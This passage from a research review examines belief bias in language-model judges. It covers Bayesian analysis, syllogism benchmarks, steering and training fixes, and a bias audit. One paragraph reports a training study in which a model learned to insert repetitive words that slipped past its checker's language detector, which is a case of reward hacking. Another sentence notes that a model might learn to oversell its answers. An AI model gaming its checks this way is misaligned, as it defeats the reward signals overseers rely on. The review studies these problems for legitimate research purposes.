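*LUCID* (2026) shows that a judge can mark down the last line of a sound solution for reasons other than disbelief in its conclusion. GPT-5-mini underrated late steps, especially long ones. Its approval rate was furthest off for restatements in the last fifth of a solution, where it was 43.9 percentage points too low. These steps often summarize the final answer, but the judge may have penalized them for repetition or for depending on earlier steps. To attribute the penalty to belief bias, a researcher would have to show that it grows when the conclusion is surprising.

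If belief does play a part, its effect could spread from one step to later ones. Khalifa and colleagues noticed that once a judge had marked one step as incorrect, it was more likely to mark the following steps as incorrect. That is sometimes reasonable, since later steps may depend on the faulty one. But if a judge wrongly rejects a surprising claim, it may also reject the valid steps after it.

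The experiments with explanations are more encouraging. Coherent supporting explanations made most of Cai and colleagues' judges about 11 points less likely to reject a right answer, so a clear argument probably helps a surprising answer too. That benefit may be harder to get, though, because the argument for a surprising answer often takes an unfamiliar route, and a judge that penalizes broken flow might mistake an unfamiliar step for an irrelevant one.

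Proofs differ from all these cases because the question usually states the conclusion. An exercise that begins "prove that" presents the statement as true, so the judge has reason to believe the conclusion whether the proof is good or bad. It has to check the steps because it can't work out its own answer and compare. If judges check less carefully when they believe the conclusion, they should readily accept flawed proofs of true theorems and "proofs" of false statements that a question presents as true.

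The same wording should protect a correct proof of a surprising theorem, as long as the judge treats the source of the question as reliable. A new result that nobody has vouched for lacks that protection. The judge must then decide which is more likely to be wrong, its own expectations or an argument it can't fully check. Results from grade-school arithmetic and questions about charts are a poor basis for predicting that decision.

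## When should a judge let plausibility count?

A judge that can't fully check an argument has a good reason to look at its conclusion. If a page of algebra ends with 1 = 2, you know there is a mistake before you find it. A judge that ignores such signs will pass flawed arguments it could have caught, so some of what researchers count as belief bias may be sensible caution.

### What a pass is worth

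Suppose a judge's check passes 95% of sound arguments and 20% of flawed ones. (These figures are invented.) Write $H$ for the first rate and $F$ for the second. Bayes' theorem gives the odds that an argument is sound once it has passed:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{H}{F}$$

Here a pass multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. For an argument that had a 10% chance of being sound beforehand, the probability becomes

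$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.95}{0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.20} \approx 0.35$$

The table adds other starting points, and a better check that passes only 1% of flawed arguments.

| Chance of being sound before the check | After a pass, $F$ = 20% | After a pass, $F$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 83% | 99% |
| 10% | 35% | 91% |
| 1% | 5% | 49% |

If the judge accepts only arguments that are more likely sound than not, it rejects an argument that starts with a 10% chance of being sound, even if the argument passes the weaker check. With that check, the judge rejects every argument that starts below about 17% and accepts every argument that starts above about 94%, whether or not it passes, so reading the argument doesn't change the verdict in those ranges.

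This policy still leads to fewer errors. Of 1,000 arguments with a 10% chance of being sound, 100 are sound. Rejecting all 1,000 produces 100 errors, while trusting the weaker check produces 185 (180 false acceptances and 5 false rejections). But all 100 errors are rejections of sound arguments with surprising conclusions. If rejecting a sound argument is more than about 1.9 times as bad as accepting a flawed one, the judge should trust the check.

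Trusting the better check produces only 14 errors, so plausibility deserves less weight as checking improves. A formal proof checker such as Lean comes close to perfect checking, so a surprising theorem is hardly a reason to doubt a proof that Lean accepts. It can still be a reason to reread the theorem because, as Gupta and Joshi point out, Lean doesn't check that the formal statement means what its author intended.

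The quality of a check also depends on who wrote the argument. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge each other's answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. If it passed 95% of right answers from both, a pass would raise an answer's chance of being right from 10% to 25% for the weaker writer, but only to 11% for the stronger one. As models get better at writing convincing mistakes, a judge that doesn't improve has more reason to rely on plausibility.

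The calculation behind this defense starts with the chance that the argument is sound, which can't be higher than the chance that its conclusion is true. An unlikely conclusion is therefore strong evidence against an argument, but a likely one is weak evidence for it, since bad arguments for true claims are easy to write. So the calculation can excuse a judge that doubts a surprising proof, but it is a much weaker excuse for one that accepts the argument that roses are flowers because both need water.

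### The dispute about people

Psychologists debated this question about people first. Over and Evans describe in *Human Reasoning* how many psychologists replaced classical logic with probability theory as the standard for good reasoning, partly because of work by Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater. People mostly reason from things they believe to some degree, and rarely from premises a stranger tells them to assume. Evans, who ran the 1983 experiments, now writes with Over that failing to suspend one's beliefs on a psychologist's instruction "cannot, in itself, be irrational".

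Similar defenses exist for everyday arguments. In a classic experiment, supporters and opponents of capital punishment each found the studies that supported their own side more convincing. Cognition and Culture's *Blatant bias and blood libel* describes a later Bayesian analysis in which Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock found the participants' reasoning acceptable.

Trippas's *Motivated Reasoning and Response Bias* gives the traditional reply that validity doesn't depend on content, so any influence of belief on a judgment of validity is a bias. In *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) also treat evaluating evidence in a way that favors one's prior opinions as a bias.

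Some people can also set their beliefs aside when the task calls for it. Over and Evans describe a 2010 experiment in which one group rated how far they believed a conclusion, and everyone gave lower ratings when a premise was hard to believe. Another group had to assume that the premises were true and decide what necessarily followed. In that group, only the people with lower scores on an intelligence test gave lower ratings when a premise was hard to believe. The higher scorers used their beliefs only when the question allowed it, which is what you would want from a judge.

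The Bayesian standard is more forgiving, but it doesn't excuse everything either. If you are 90% sure of $p$, and 80% sure of $q$ given $p$, you can't coherently be less than 72% sure of $q$. In *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, Cruz, Hayes and colleagues tested whether people respect limits of this kind. For most argument types, people gave coherent answers more often than chance would predict, whether or not the premises were believable. When they did break the limits, they were most often underconfident in arguments with unbelievable premises.

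### It depends on what the judge has to decide

Whether plausibility should count depends on which of the four things "grade this" means. It clearly should count when the judge is assessing truth, and it shouldn't when the judge is matching an answer to a key. Validity doesn't depend on plausibility either, although a judge can sometimes use plausibility as a clue to validity. In most proofs the premises are known to be true, so a false conclusion would mean that some step is invalid, and doubt about the conclusion is a reason to recheck the steps. In the syllogism tests, the premises can be false, such as "all canines are cats", and then a false conclusion isn't evidence of a bad inference.

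People disagree about whether plausibility should count toward an argument's quality. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, propose a Bayesian theory in which two arguments of the same form can differ in strength because of their content. That seems right, since "Nobody has found a side effect" is a much better argument after ten large trials than after none. But a Bayesian can still separate an argument's strength from the prior probability of its conclusion. An argument that should move a reader from 1% to 20% multiplies the odds by about 25, while one that should move a reader from 90% to 91% multiplies them by about 1.1. The first is far stronger, although it leaves the reader unconvinced. An essay grader should reward how much an argument changes the odds, because a grader that rewards the final level of belief will prefer the second argument.

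### Counting the same belief twice

Baccini and Hartmann (2022), in *The Myside Bias in Argument Evaluation*, offer a Bayesian defense of letting belief affect the perceived strength of an argument as well. Let $x$ be $F/H$, so that a smaller $x$ means a stronger argument, and let $b$ be the prior belief in the conclusion. In their model, a biased person replaces $x$ with

$$x' = x \cdot \frac{2(1-b)^\gamma}{b^\gamma + (1-b)^\gamma}$$

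where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Someone with no opinion ($b = 0.5$) sees the argument as it is. With $b = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, $x'$ is 1.5 times $x$, and the 35% in the earlier example falls to 26%.

Baccini and Hartmann's justification is that the person learns two things, the argument and whether its conclusion fits their background beliefs. They acknowledge that this fit also helped to set the prior, but answer that the argument prompts a fresh look at it. A fresh look is useful if the argument reveals a connection the person had missed, but otherwise the same evidence counts twice. Baccini and Hartmann also choose the probabilities in the derivation to produce the formula, which shows that the bias could be rational under those assumptions but not that people meet them.

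The model has an odd consequence that might help to expose the error. Take two arguments of equal strength on opposite sides, one that doubles the odds and one that halves them. An ordinary Bayesian who starts at 50% ends at 50%. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the person in the model ends at 55% after hearing the supporting argument first and at 46% after hearing it second. (Model judges can be sensitive to order for other reasons, so an order effect alone wouldn't prove much.)

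A model judge could easily count plausibility twice. An implausible conclusion may make sound steps look suspicious, which lowers the chance of a pass. The judge or its developer may then discount the result again because the conclusion is unlikely. If the full prior odds enter twice, the argument that started at 10% ends at 5.5% after a pass instead of 35%. With the better check, it ends at 54% instead of 91%.

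Adding judges that share the belief repeats the problem. Passing the weaker check twice would raise the 10% argument's probability to 71% if the two results were independent, but judges are rarely independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models together provided only about as much information as two independent votes. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a single model gained almost nothing by scoring its own candidate answers, but agreement among different models helped pick better ones.

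### When the prior is wrong

All these calculations assume that one in ten of the arguments to which the judge gives a 10% prior probability of being sound is sound. Suppose the judge gives 10% to a class of arguments of which half are sound. It still rejects them all and gets 500 of every 1,000 wrong, whereas trusting the weaker check would have produced 125 errors. The mistaken prior therefore adds 375 errors per thousand, while the correct prior in the earlier example prevented 85. The judge can't tell the two situations apart by examining its own reasoning, because the arithmetic is the same in both.

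Slate Star Codex's *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) describes an opponent of vaccines as someone who is attempting normal reasoning but has somehow acquired a very strong false belief and gives new evidence too little weight. A model judge that learned a popular misconception in training would be in the same position.

Judges that solve the problem themselves can also form a wrong belief while grading. Zhou and colleagues had a second model examine cases where a judge had rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, and it found a mistake in the judge's own solution in 39.1% of them. These judges weren't relying on plausibility in the usual sense, but they also formed confident wrong expectations and rejected correct answers.

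### What happens when the score picks the answer

A judge's bias also matters when developers use its scores to pick the best of several answers or to train a model. The effects on selection and training described below are derived rather than measured.

Let $r$ be the judge's false rejection rate on some kind of question and $f$ its false acceptance rate. Right answers then earn, on average,

$$J = (1 - r) - f$$

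more reward than wrong ones. In a common training method, a model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's reward counts relative to the group's average. Gupta and Joshi explain that $J$ then scales the learning signal, if the errors are otherwise random. The last column below shows what happens to selection when half of a large pool of answers are right and the developer picks at random from those the judge accepts.

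| Kind of question | $r$ | $f$ | $J$ | Chance of picking a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | 20% | 0.75 | 83% |
| Right answer is surprising | 50% | 20% | 0.30 | 71% |
| Right answer is surprising, wrong one is familiar | 50% | 60% | −0.10 | 45% |

In the last row, the judge does more harm than picking at random, and training on its verdicts would push the model away from the truth. An average would hide this, because $J$ is still 0.73 overall if 2% of questions are of this kind and the rest are ordinary.

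Picking only the highest-scoring answer can be even harsher on right answers that sound wrong. Suppose one of eight answers is right, scores follow a bell curve, and right answers score one standard deviation higher on average. The right answer then scores highest 39% of the time. If it loses one standard deviation for sounding wrong, that falls to 12.5%, the same as chance. The penalty matters only when the answers disagree, because it lowers all eight scores equally if they reach the same surprising conclusion.

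### What training studies have measured

Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies of imperfect checkers describes none that relates a checker's errors to how surprising the right answer is. In one of those studies, correcting false rejections raised a model's final score from 51.8 to 54.5. But *TinyV* (2025) traces most of the false rejections it found to differences in language, format and notation, which have nothing to do with belief.

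In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on arithmetic problems, using a checker that consistently rejected some correct answers. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common format, both models learned to avoid that format and ended up about as accurate as with a perfect checker. When it rejected everything in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive English words that got past the language detector.

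This is less reassuring than it looks, because those models could avoid the trigger and still give the right answer. If the trigger is the answer itself, a model can only be sure of avoiding it by answering wrongly. A model might also learn to argue more persuasively for the surprising answer, which could help or could teach it to oversell. Egashira and colleagues note that if a checker rejects everything in some domain, training there will at best plateau, because the model gets no useful signal.

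The closest measured case is a training method that uses no separate judge. The model answers each problem many times, and training rewards the most common answer, so a right answer that is less common earns nothing. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems through such training in three small models. Overall, the models got worse on 21.6% of problems and newly learned 0.7%. Among the problems that Llama 3.2 3B ended up failing on one mathematics benchmark, the right answer was the most common about 58% of the time at the start of training and almost never in the final third.

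The model's average accuracy on that benchmark rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, even though Lin and colleagues class 54% of the problems as degraded. Many of those declines must have been small, or the average couldn't have risen. For Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three models, only 0.8% of problems on the same benchmark degraded. An unpopular answer may also still be plausible, and a separate judge wouldn't change along with the model it trains unless developers kept updating it. Still, the experiment shows that rewarding a model for answers it already tends to give can eliminate correct answers even as average accuracy improves.

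## Which corrections have been tested, and how well do they work?

Developers can try to correct a biased judge by changing the text it reads, its activations, its training or its instructions. On syllogisms, replacing the subject matter with letters and using a program to check the argument's form removes the bias almost completely. Changing the judge's activations or training also greatly reduces it. Nobody appears to have shown that any of these methods makes a judge fairer to surprising conclusions in essays or long proofs.

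### A competition on syllogisms

Many of the results come from Task 11 of SemEval-2026, a yearly language-processing competition. Entrants received 960 English syllogisms, divided almost evenly among the four combinations of validity and plausibility, and had to build systems that judge validity regardless of subject matter. The basic test used short English arguments. Harder versions added irrelevant premises, used 12 languages, or did both.

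The ranking depends on a measure called the total content effect, which differs from the content effect score (CE). Write $A_{VP}$ and $A_{VI}$ for a system's accuracy on valid arguments with plausible and implausible conclusions, and $A_{IP}$ and $A_{II}$ for its accuracy on the corresponding invalid ones. Then

$$TCE = \frac{|A_{VP}-A_{VI}| + |A_{IP}-A_{II}| + |A_{VP}-A_{IP}| + |A_{VI}-A_{II}|}{4}$$

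Only half of this formula concerns plausibility. The last two differences compare valid with invalid arguments, so they measure a general leaning towards one verdict. Suppose a system accepts every valid argument and 20% of the invalid ones, whatever they are about. Its CE is 0, but its total content effect is 10 points. (The content effects quoted earlier from *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* use this measure, so part of the 31.1 points for GPT-20B may be a leaning of this kind.)

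The final score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 + \ln(1 + TCE)}$$

On the basic test of 191 arguments, a single error lowers the score from 100 to 57.7. Four errors, one in each cell, lower it only to 95.8 because the cells stay balanced. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026) reprints the leaderboard that contains both scores.

Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, criticize the ranking for this sensitivity. They considered an unbiased system with the same accuracy $a$ in every cell. With $N$ arguments per cell, chance alone gives it an expected total content effect of about

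$$200\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{\pi N}}$$

For a system with 98% accuracy on the basic test, this is 2.3 points, enough to cut its score to less than half of a perfect system's. Simulations showed that chance could easily explain the content effect of all but four submissions. Even with 1,000 test arguments, one error would lower a perfect system's score by more than 15 points.

### Replacing the words with letters

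The validity of a syllogism depends only on its form, so a system can ignore the subject matter. Each of the three statements has one of four types ("all", "no", "some" or "some are not"), and the terms can be arranged in four ways, which makes 256 possible forms, of which 24 are valid. Muhamad and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each argument in terms of A, B and C. A short program then identified the argument's form and checked whether it was one of the 24. The system got every argument in the basic test right, for a score of 100. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, report the same score with a similar lookup.

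There was little bias left to remove, however. Gemini judged 98.4% of the arguments correctly by itself, and at least one of its supposed errors was arguably correct:

> No bikes are cars. All bikes are vehicles. Therefore, some vehicles are bikes.

Muhamad and colleagues present this as an example of plausibility bias because Gemini called the argument valid and the answer key marks it invalid. But if all bikes are vehicles and at least one bike exists, some vehicles are bikes, and the task makes that assumption about existence elsewhere. The key apparently marks the argument invalid because it doesn't have the structure of a proper syllogism, and the lookup follows the same convention. A perfect score therefore measures agreement with the key, which can differ from logical correctness.

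The rewriting can also fail. One valid argument used the terms "dog", "poodle" and "canine", but its French version used "chien" for both "dog" and "canine". With only two terms left, the program couldn't find a valid form and rejected the argument. First rewriting the logical structure in English solved such problems, and the system scored 100 on the basic test in 12 languages too.

Another way to remove content is to replace real words with placeholders in the training data. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained Qwen2.5-7B this way and reached 96.34% accuracy with a total content effect of 2.15. An unbiased model with that accuracy would have an average total content effect of about 3.1 by chance, so the result is not evidence of remaining bias.

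They also combined this model with a stronger one that had made a single error. Using the smaller model's answer for that one argument raised the score from 57.68 to 100. But the smaller model had made seven errors, so the two must have disagreed on eight arguments. The combined system is useful only if it can reliably identify which of the eight answers to change.

Even a small text classifier that can't hold a conversation can do well on this test. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained one on about 23,500 syllogisms, most of them generated by rules that cover all 256 forms. It scored 100 on the basic test, with or without the special training terms they had designed to reduce bias. On the multilingual test with irrelevant premises, its accuracy was 89%. Training with symbols doesn't guarantee a high score. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*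 (2026) describes small language models trained on a mixture of ordinary sentences and logical notation, the best of which scored only 27.80.

### Letting a solver decide

A theorem prover can handle much more of logic than a lookup table, which works only for syllogisms. Kartáč and colleagues had Qwen3-4B translate each sentence into a logical formula, then gave the formulas to Prover9, a program that searches for proofs. On 500 validation arguments, accuracy rose from 84% when the same model judged the arguments directly to 96% with Prover9, and the total content effect fell from 14.7 to 2.3.

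The improvement came from the prover. When the model translated the arguments and then judged the formulas itself, accuracy fell to 79% and the content effect rose to 20.2. The formulas still contained words such as "computer", so the translation hadn't removed the subject matter. The results were no different when the model translated one sentence at a time instead of seeing the whole argument, which suggests that seeing the conclusion didn't distort the translation of these short arguments.

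FregeLogic has five combinations of model and prompt vote on each argument, and uses a solver called Z3 only when they split 3–2. A model then extracts the argument's logical structure, and Z3 decides. Z3 decided 76 of the 960 training arguments and overruled the majority on 30 of them, correctly on 19 and wrongly on 11. Accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.3%, and the total content effect fell from 3.39 to 2.85.

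The error rates tell a less encouraging story about valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions:

| System | Valid, believable: rejected | Valid, unbelievable: rejected | Invalid, believable: accepted | Invalid, unbelievable: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote only | 4.1% | 4.0% | 9.8% | 8.1% |
| Vote, with solver for 3–2 splits | 4.4% | 6.2% | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Solver only | 49.5% | 46.1% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

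With the solver, the system accepted fewer invalid arguments but rejected more valid ones with unbelievable conclusions. Its rejection rate for these valid arguments rose from 4.0% to 6.2%. That is a difference of only about five arguments, so it could be chance, but this error matters most for correct, counterintuitive answers. The official measure still improved because the system became better balanced between valid and invalid arguments.

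In all 11 of its wrong decisions, the solver rejected a valid argument. Z3 made no mistakes, but the model sometimes gave it the wrong structure. For example, the model misread "there are no humans that are not made of glass", which means that all humans are made of glass. A translation error usually makes a valid argument invalid but seldom makes an invalid one valid, so a solver with an unreliable translator produces mostly false rejections. Eight of the 11 arguments had unbelievable content, and *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* suggests that absurd premises may be harder to translate. The results for the solver alone don't support this, since it rejected believable valid arguments slightly more often than unbelievable ones.

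Those results also show how misleading the total content effect can be. It is 26.3 for the solver alone, even though the table gives a CE of about −0.02. The solver rejects almost half of all valid arguments, and the believability of their conclusions has almost no effect on its answers.

The next table compares each system's content effect with the one that Kartáč and colleagues' formula predicts for an unbiased system of the same accuracy. The FregeLogic results come from test groups of training arguments, each about the size of the basic test.

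| System | Accuracy | Total content effect | Expected without bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muhamad and colleagues, letters and lookup | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Muhamad and colleagues, Gemini alone | 98.4% | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Li and colleagues, training with placeholders | 96.3% | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Kartáč and colleagues, translation and prover | 95.3% | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| FregeLogic, vote only | 93.4% | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| FregeLogic, with solver | 94.3% | 2.9 | 3.8 |

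None of these systems has a content effect clearly larger than chance would produce, so the competition can't show which one best removes belief bias.

### Changing activations

Developers who can see inside a model can leave its input alone and change its activations. The debiasing vector from Bertolazzi and colleagues does this, and so does the method of Valentino and colleagues, who computed the average difference between activations that led to correct verdicts and activations that led to biased ones. They added a multiple of that difference to the activation at the last token of each prompt. These are some of their results on 2,400 test arguments, using the same total content effect as SemEval:

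| Model and method | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | Content effect, before | Content effect, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, fixed steering | 58.2% | 73.6% | 44.0 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, fixed steering | 85.0% | 83.3% | 8.5 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fixed steering | 88.9% | 89.9% | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with solved examples, fixed steering | 40.6% | 30.7% | 20.3 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fixed steering | 77.8% | 77.8% | 17.5 | 17.5 |
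| Llama 3.2 3B, conditional steering | 77.8% | 92.6% | 17.5 | 4.0 |

Valentino and colleagues chose the steering strength using the ratio of accuracy to content effect. They apparently calculated it on the test arguments, which would inflate the reported results. The ratio can also rise when steering makes a model worse. For Llama 3.1 8B with solved examples in its prompt, it rose slightly even though accuracy fell from 41% to 31%.

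Steering in one direction made the models more accurate on valid arguments, and steering in the other made them more accurate on invalid ones, as you would expect if the vector changes how readily they judge an argument valid. The total content effect includes any bias towards one verdict, so some of the improvement may be unrelated to plausibility.

No fixed steering strength helped Llama 3.2 3B, so Valentino and colleagues let the direction depend on the argument. Their method, K-CAST, finds the training arguments whose activations are most similar to those of the new argument. If most of them are valid, it steers the model towards "valid", and otherwise towards "invalid". Accuracy rose by almost 15 percentage points.

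But the neighbors' vote already classifies the argument as valid or invalid, using labelled examples. The result shows that the model's activations contain information about validity that its answers don't fully reflect. To find out whether steering improves on the vote itself, researchers would have to compare the steered model with a system that only reports the vote.

Maraia and colleagues tried to make a model process an argument in real words as if its terms were letters. They trained small networks, called Abstractors, to predict the activations that the version with letters would produce, then blended these predictions into the model's activations in several layers. On their scale, where a perfect judge scores 100, the average for six models rose from 58 to 97. Conventional fine-tuning of three of the models worked about as well. The Abstractors were trained only on English arguments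 but also helped in other languages, with average scores of 86 in six widely used languages and 68 in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

The steered models were 4% to 17% more accurate than the same models were on arguments written with letters, so removing the subject matter can't be the whole explanation. Maraia and colleagues attribute the difference to less noise in the activations. Another explanation is that the Abstractors learned to recognize valid arguments. Their training pulled each prediction towards a correctly judged argument with the same validity and away from one with the opposite validity. The data contained only 24 logical forms, so validity may not have been hard to learn.

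Both methods have side effects. Valentino and colleagues found that steering raised perplexity, a measure of error in predicting ordinary text, by 2% to 4% for two models and by 9% to 12% for Gemma 2 9B. Gemma's accuracy on ProntoQA, a test of deduction from several premises, fell from 62% to 52%, while the other two models gained 3 to 4 points. For the Abstractors, perplexity rose by no more than 5% at the best settings. But accuracy on general exam questions fell, more for factual subjects such as geography than for algebra and formal logic.

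Losing factual knowledge doesn't affect a model's ability to judge syllogisms, but it would hurt an essay grader that has to decide whether the premises are true. Developers could turn the steering on only when the judge checks an inference. Steering requires access to the model's activations, which rules out the closed models that many developers use as judges.

### Changing the training

The most relevant training method for judges of reasoning chains comes from *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (Chi and Wang, 2026). They used a symbolic prover to build correct chains of reasoning, then made a flawed copy of each. The copy is identical up to a chosen step, where the program inserts an error. The prover checks that the new step doesn't follow from the earlier ones, and the program recalculates everything after it as if the error were true. Both chains are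 then translated into ordinary language with the same names and background. The flawed chain reads coherently, and the exact location of its first error is known.

Chi and Wang trained process reward models on these pairs and used them to pick the best of eight answers to logic problems. Average accuracy rose from 52.8% to 59.1% with Llama 3.1 8B and from 56.7% to 61.5% with Qwen2.5 7B. Training on any kind of reasoning could account for part of that gain, since the best competing reward models reached 57.5% and 61.0%.

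The training transferred only weakly to mathematics. On ProcessBench, Llama's average F1 score for locating the first error rose from 4.1 out of 100 to 10.0 with 5,000 training examples and to 19.2 with 20,000. Even the highest of these scores is too low for the model to be of much use as a judge.

Gemini 3.1 correctly classified 94% of the steps in 100 of the paired chains, but it found the first error in only 82.5% of the chains. GPT-5 correctly classified 87% of the steps and found the first error in 57.5% of the chains. A judge that seems good at checking steps can therefore still often fail to find where an argument goes wrong.

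None of this directly tests a correction for belief bias, because Chi and Wang didn't vary how believable the conclusions were. Recalculating the later steps can also change the conclusion, so a judge could learn to reject the flawed copy by its conclusion. A version aimed at belief bias would include sound chains with surprising conclusions and flawed chains with believable ones, so that the believability of the conclusion no longer predicted the label.

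Another proposal is to train judges on knowledge conflicts, for example by rewarding them for following answer keys that contradict what they learned in earlier training. The swapped keys from Lee and colleagues would suit this purpose. This training might stop a judge from rejecting a surprising answer that matches the key, but it could also teach the judge to follow mistaken keys without flagging the mistakes. Training the judge to grade by the key and separately report possible errors in it would reduce that risk.

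### Changing the instructions

Telling a judge to ignore its beliefs is the easiest correction, and it has mostly failed. It didn't remove the bias when models rated persuasiveness, and it closed only about a third of GPT-4o's gap in a test with swapped answer keys. Warnings about misleading explanations barely changed the verdicts on questions about images. Li and colleagues report that prompting, repeated sampling and structured step-by-step reasoning all worked less well than training with placeholders.

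Written reasoning usually helps on syllogisms, but it sometimes increases the bias when models grade speeches or compare answers with a key. Small experiments on prompts can mislead. For example, Llama 4 Maverick's content effect rose from 3.8 to 10.1 in the FregeLogic tests, but this was measured on only 200 arguments. By the formula from Kartáč and colleagues, an unbiased model with the same accuracy would average about 5 on a test of that size, so some of the increase could be noise.

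### From three lines to a long argument

The corrections that work for syllogisms depend on separating an argument's form from its subject matter, which can't be done cleanly in an essay. If a grader replaced "vaccine" and "infection" with X and Y throughout an essay, it could no longer tell whether the evidence was any good. It could still use letters to check a single inference, but someone would first have to identify that inference.

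Translating an argument into formal logic for a solver requires judgment, because writers leave premises unstated and the translator has to decide which ones to supply. A model that believes the conclusion may add a convenient premise, as one did when it accepted the argument that no birds are cows because birds aren't mammals. A model that doubts the conclusion may leave the same kind of gap unfilled, and the solver will then reject the argument. The solver's verdict can therefore reflect the model's bias even though the solver itself is neutral.

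Even short sentences can be ambiguous. Kartáč and colleagues read "it is not true that any flower is a plant" as saying that some flowers aren't plants, but in the answer key it meant that no flowers are plants. An essay may contain hundreds of sentences more ambiguous than this one.

Long arguments also give a translator more chances to make a mistake that breaks a valid proof. If it translates each step correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all of a three-step argument right 97% of the time, but a 100-step proof only 37% of the time. The program that Muhamad and colleagues used returns "invalid" whenever it can't parse an argument. In a system for grading proofs, that rule would turn many translation failures into false rejections, probably most often for unusual proofs. A safer system would report "could not translate" as a separate result.

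Mathematicians can avoid much of this problem by submitting proofs in a formal language such as Lean, so that the judge doesn't have to translate the steps. Only the statement of the theorem still needs a human check, and it is usually much shorter than the proof. This solution isn't available for most essays or for proofs written in ordinary language.

### An audit for a working judge

Developers can test for belief bias using the kind of material their judge grades, rather than relying on results from syllogisms. The test set should include both sound and flawed answers, each with some conclusions the judge rates as likely and some it rates as unlikely. Including equal numbers of all four combinations keeps a general tendency to reject answers from being mistaken for belief bias.

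Developers can sort the conclusions by showing each one to the judge by itself, in a separate session, and asking how likely it is to be true. Ratings from people aren't a good substitute, because a model may doubt different conclusions than people do. Developers should leave famous surprising results out of the test.

Researchers can turn a sound answer into a flawed one by changing a single step, much as Chi and Wang do, but keeping the conclusion. The two answers then differ only in their reasoning. Subject experts need to check the labels. When Kartáč and colleagues examined their system's 21 errors on the validation arguments, they found that 10 were mistakes in the answer key.

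Arguments for likely and unlikely conclusions are harder to match, because an argument for a surprising conclusion may also be harder to follow. Swapping terms within the same argument solves this in simple cases, as Evans and colleagues showed with arguments about cigarettes. For longer answers, developers can choose answers of similar length and ask experts to rate how hard each one is to follow.

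The judge should then grade everything with the same prompt and settings as in normal use. Here is an invented result with 200 answers in each cell:

| | Conclusion the judge considers likely | Conclusion the judge considers unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Sound answers rejected | 10 (5%) | 30 (15%) |
| Flawed answers accepted | 40 (20%) | 16 (8%) |

This judge is right 88% of the time overall, but it rejects sound answers three times as often when it rates the conclusion unlikely. Its discriminability ($d'$) is almost the same in both columns, at 2.5 and 2.4, while its criterion rises from −0.4 to 0.2. Developers could send rejected answers with unlikely conclusions to a second check. If $d'$ had fallen sharply, they would need a judge that follows the reasoning better.

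The report should give both error rates for each column, along with the number of answers in each cell. In this example, the 10-point difference in false rejections has a margin of error of about 6 points. With only 50 answers per cell, the margin would be about 12 points, and the same difference could easily be due to chance.
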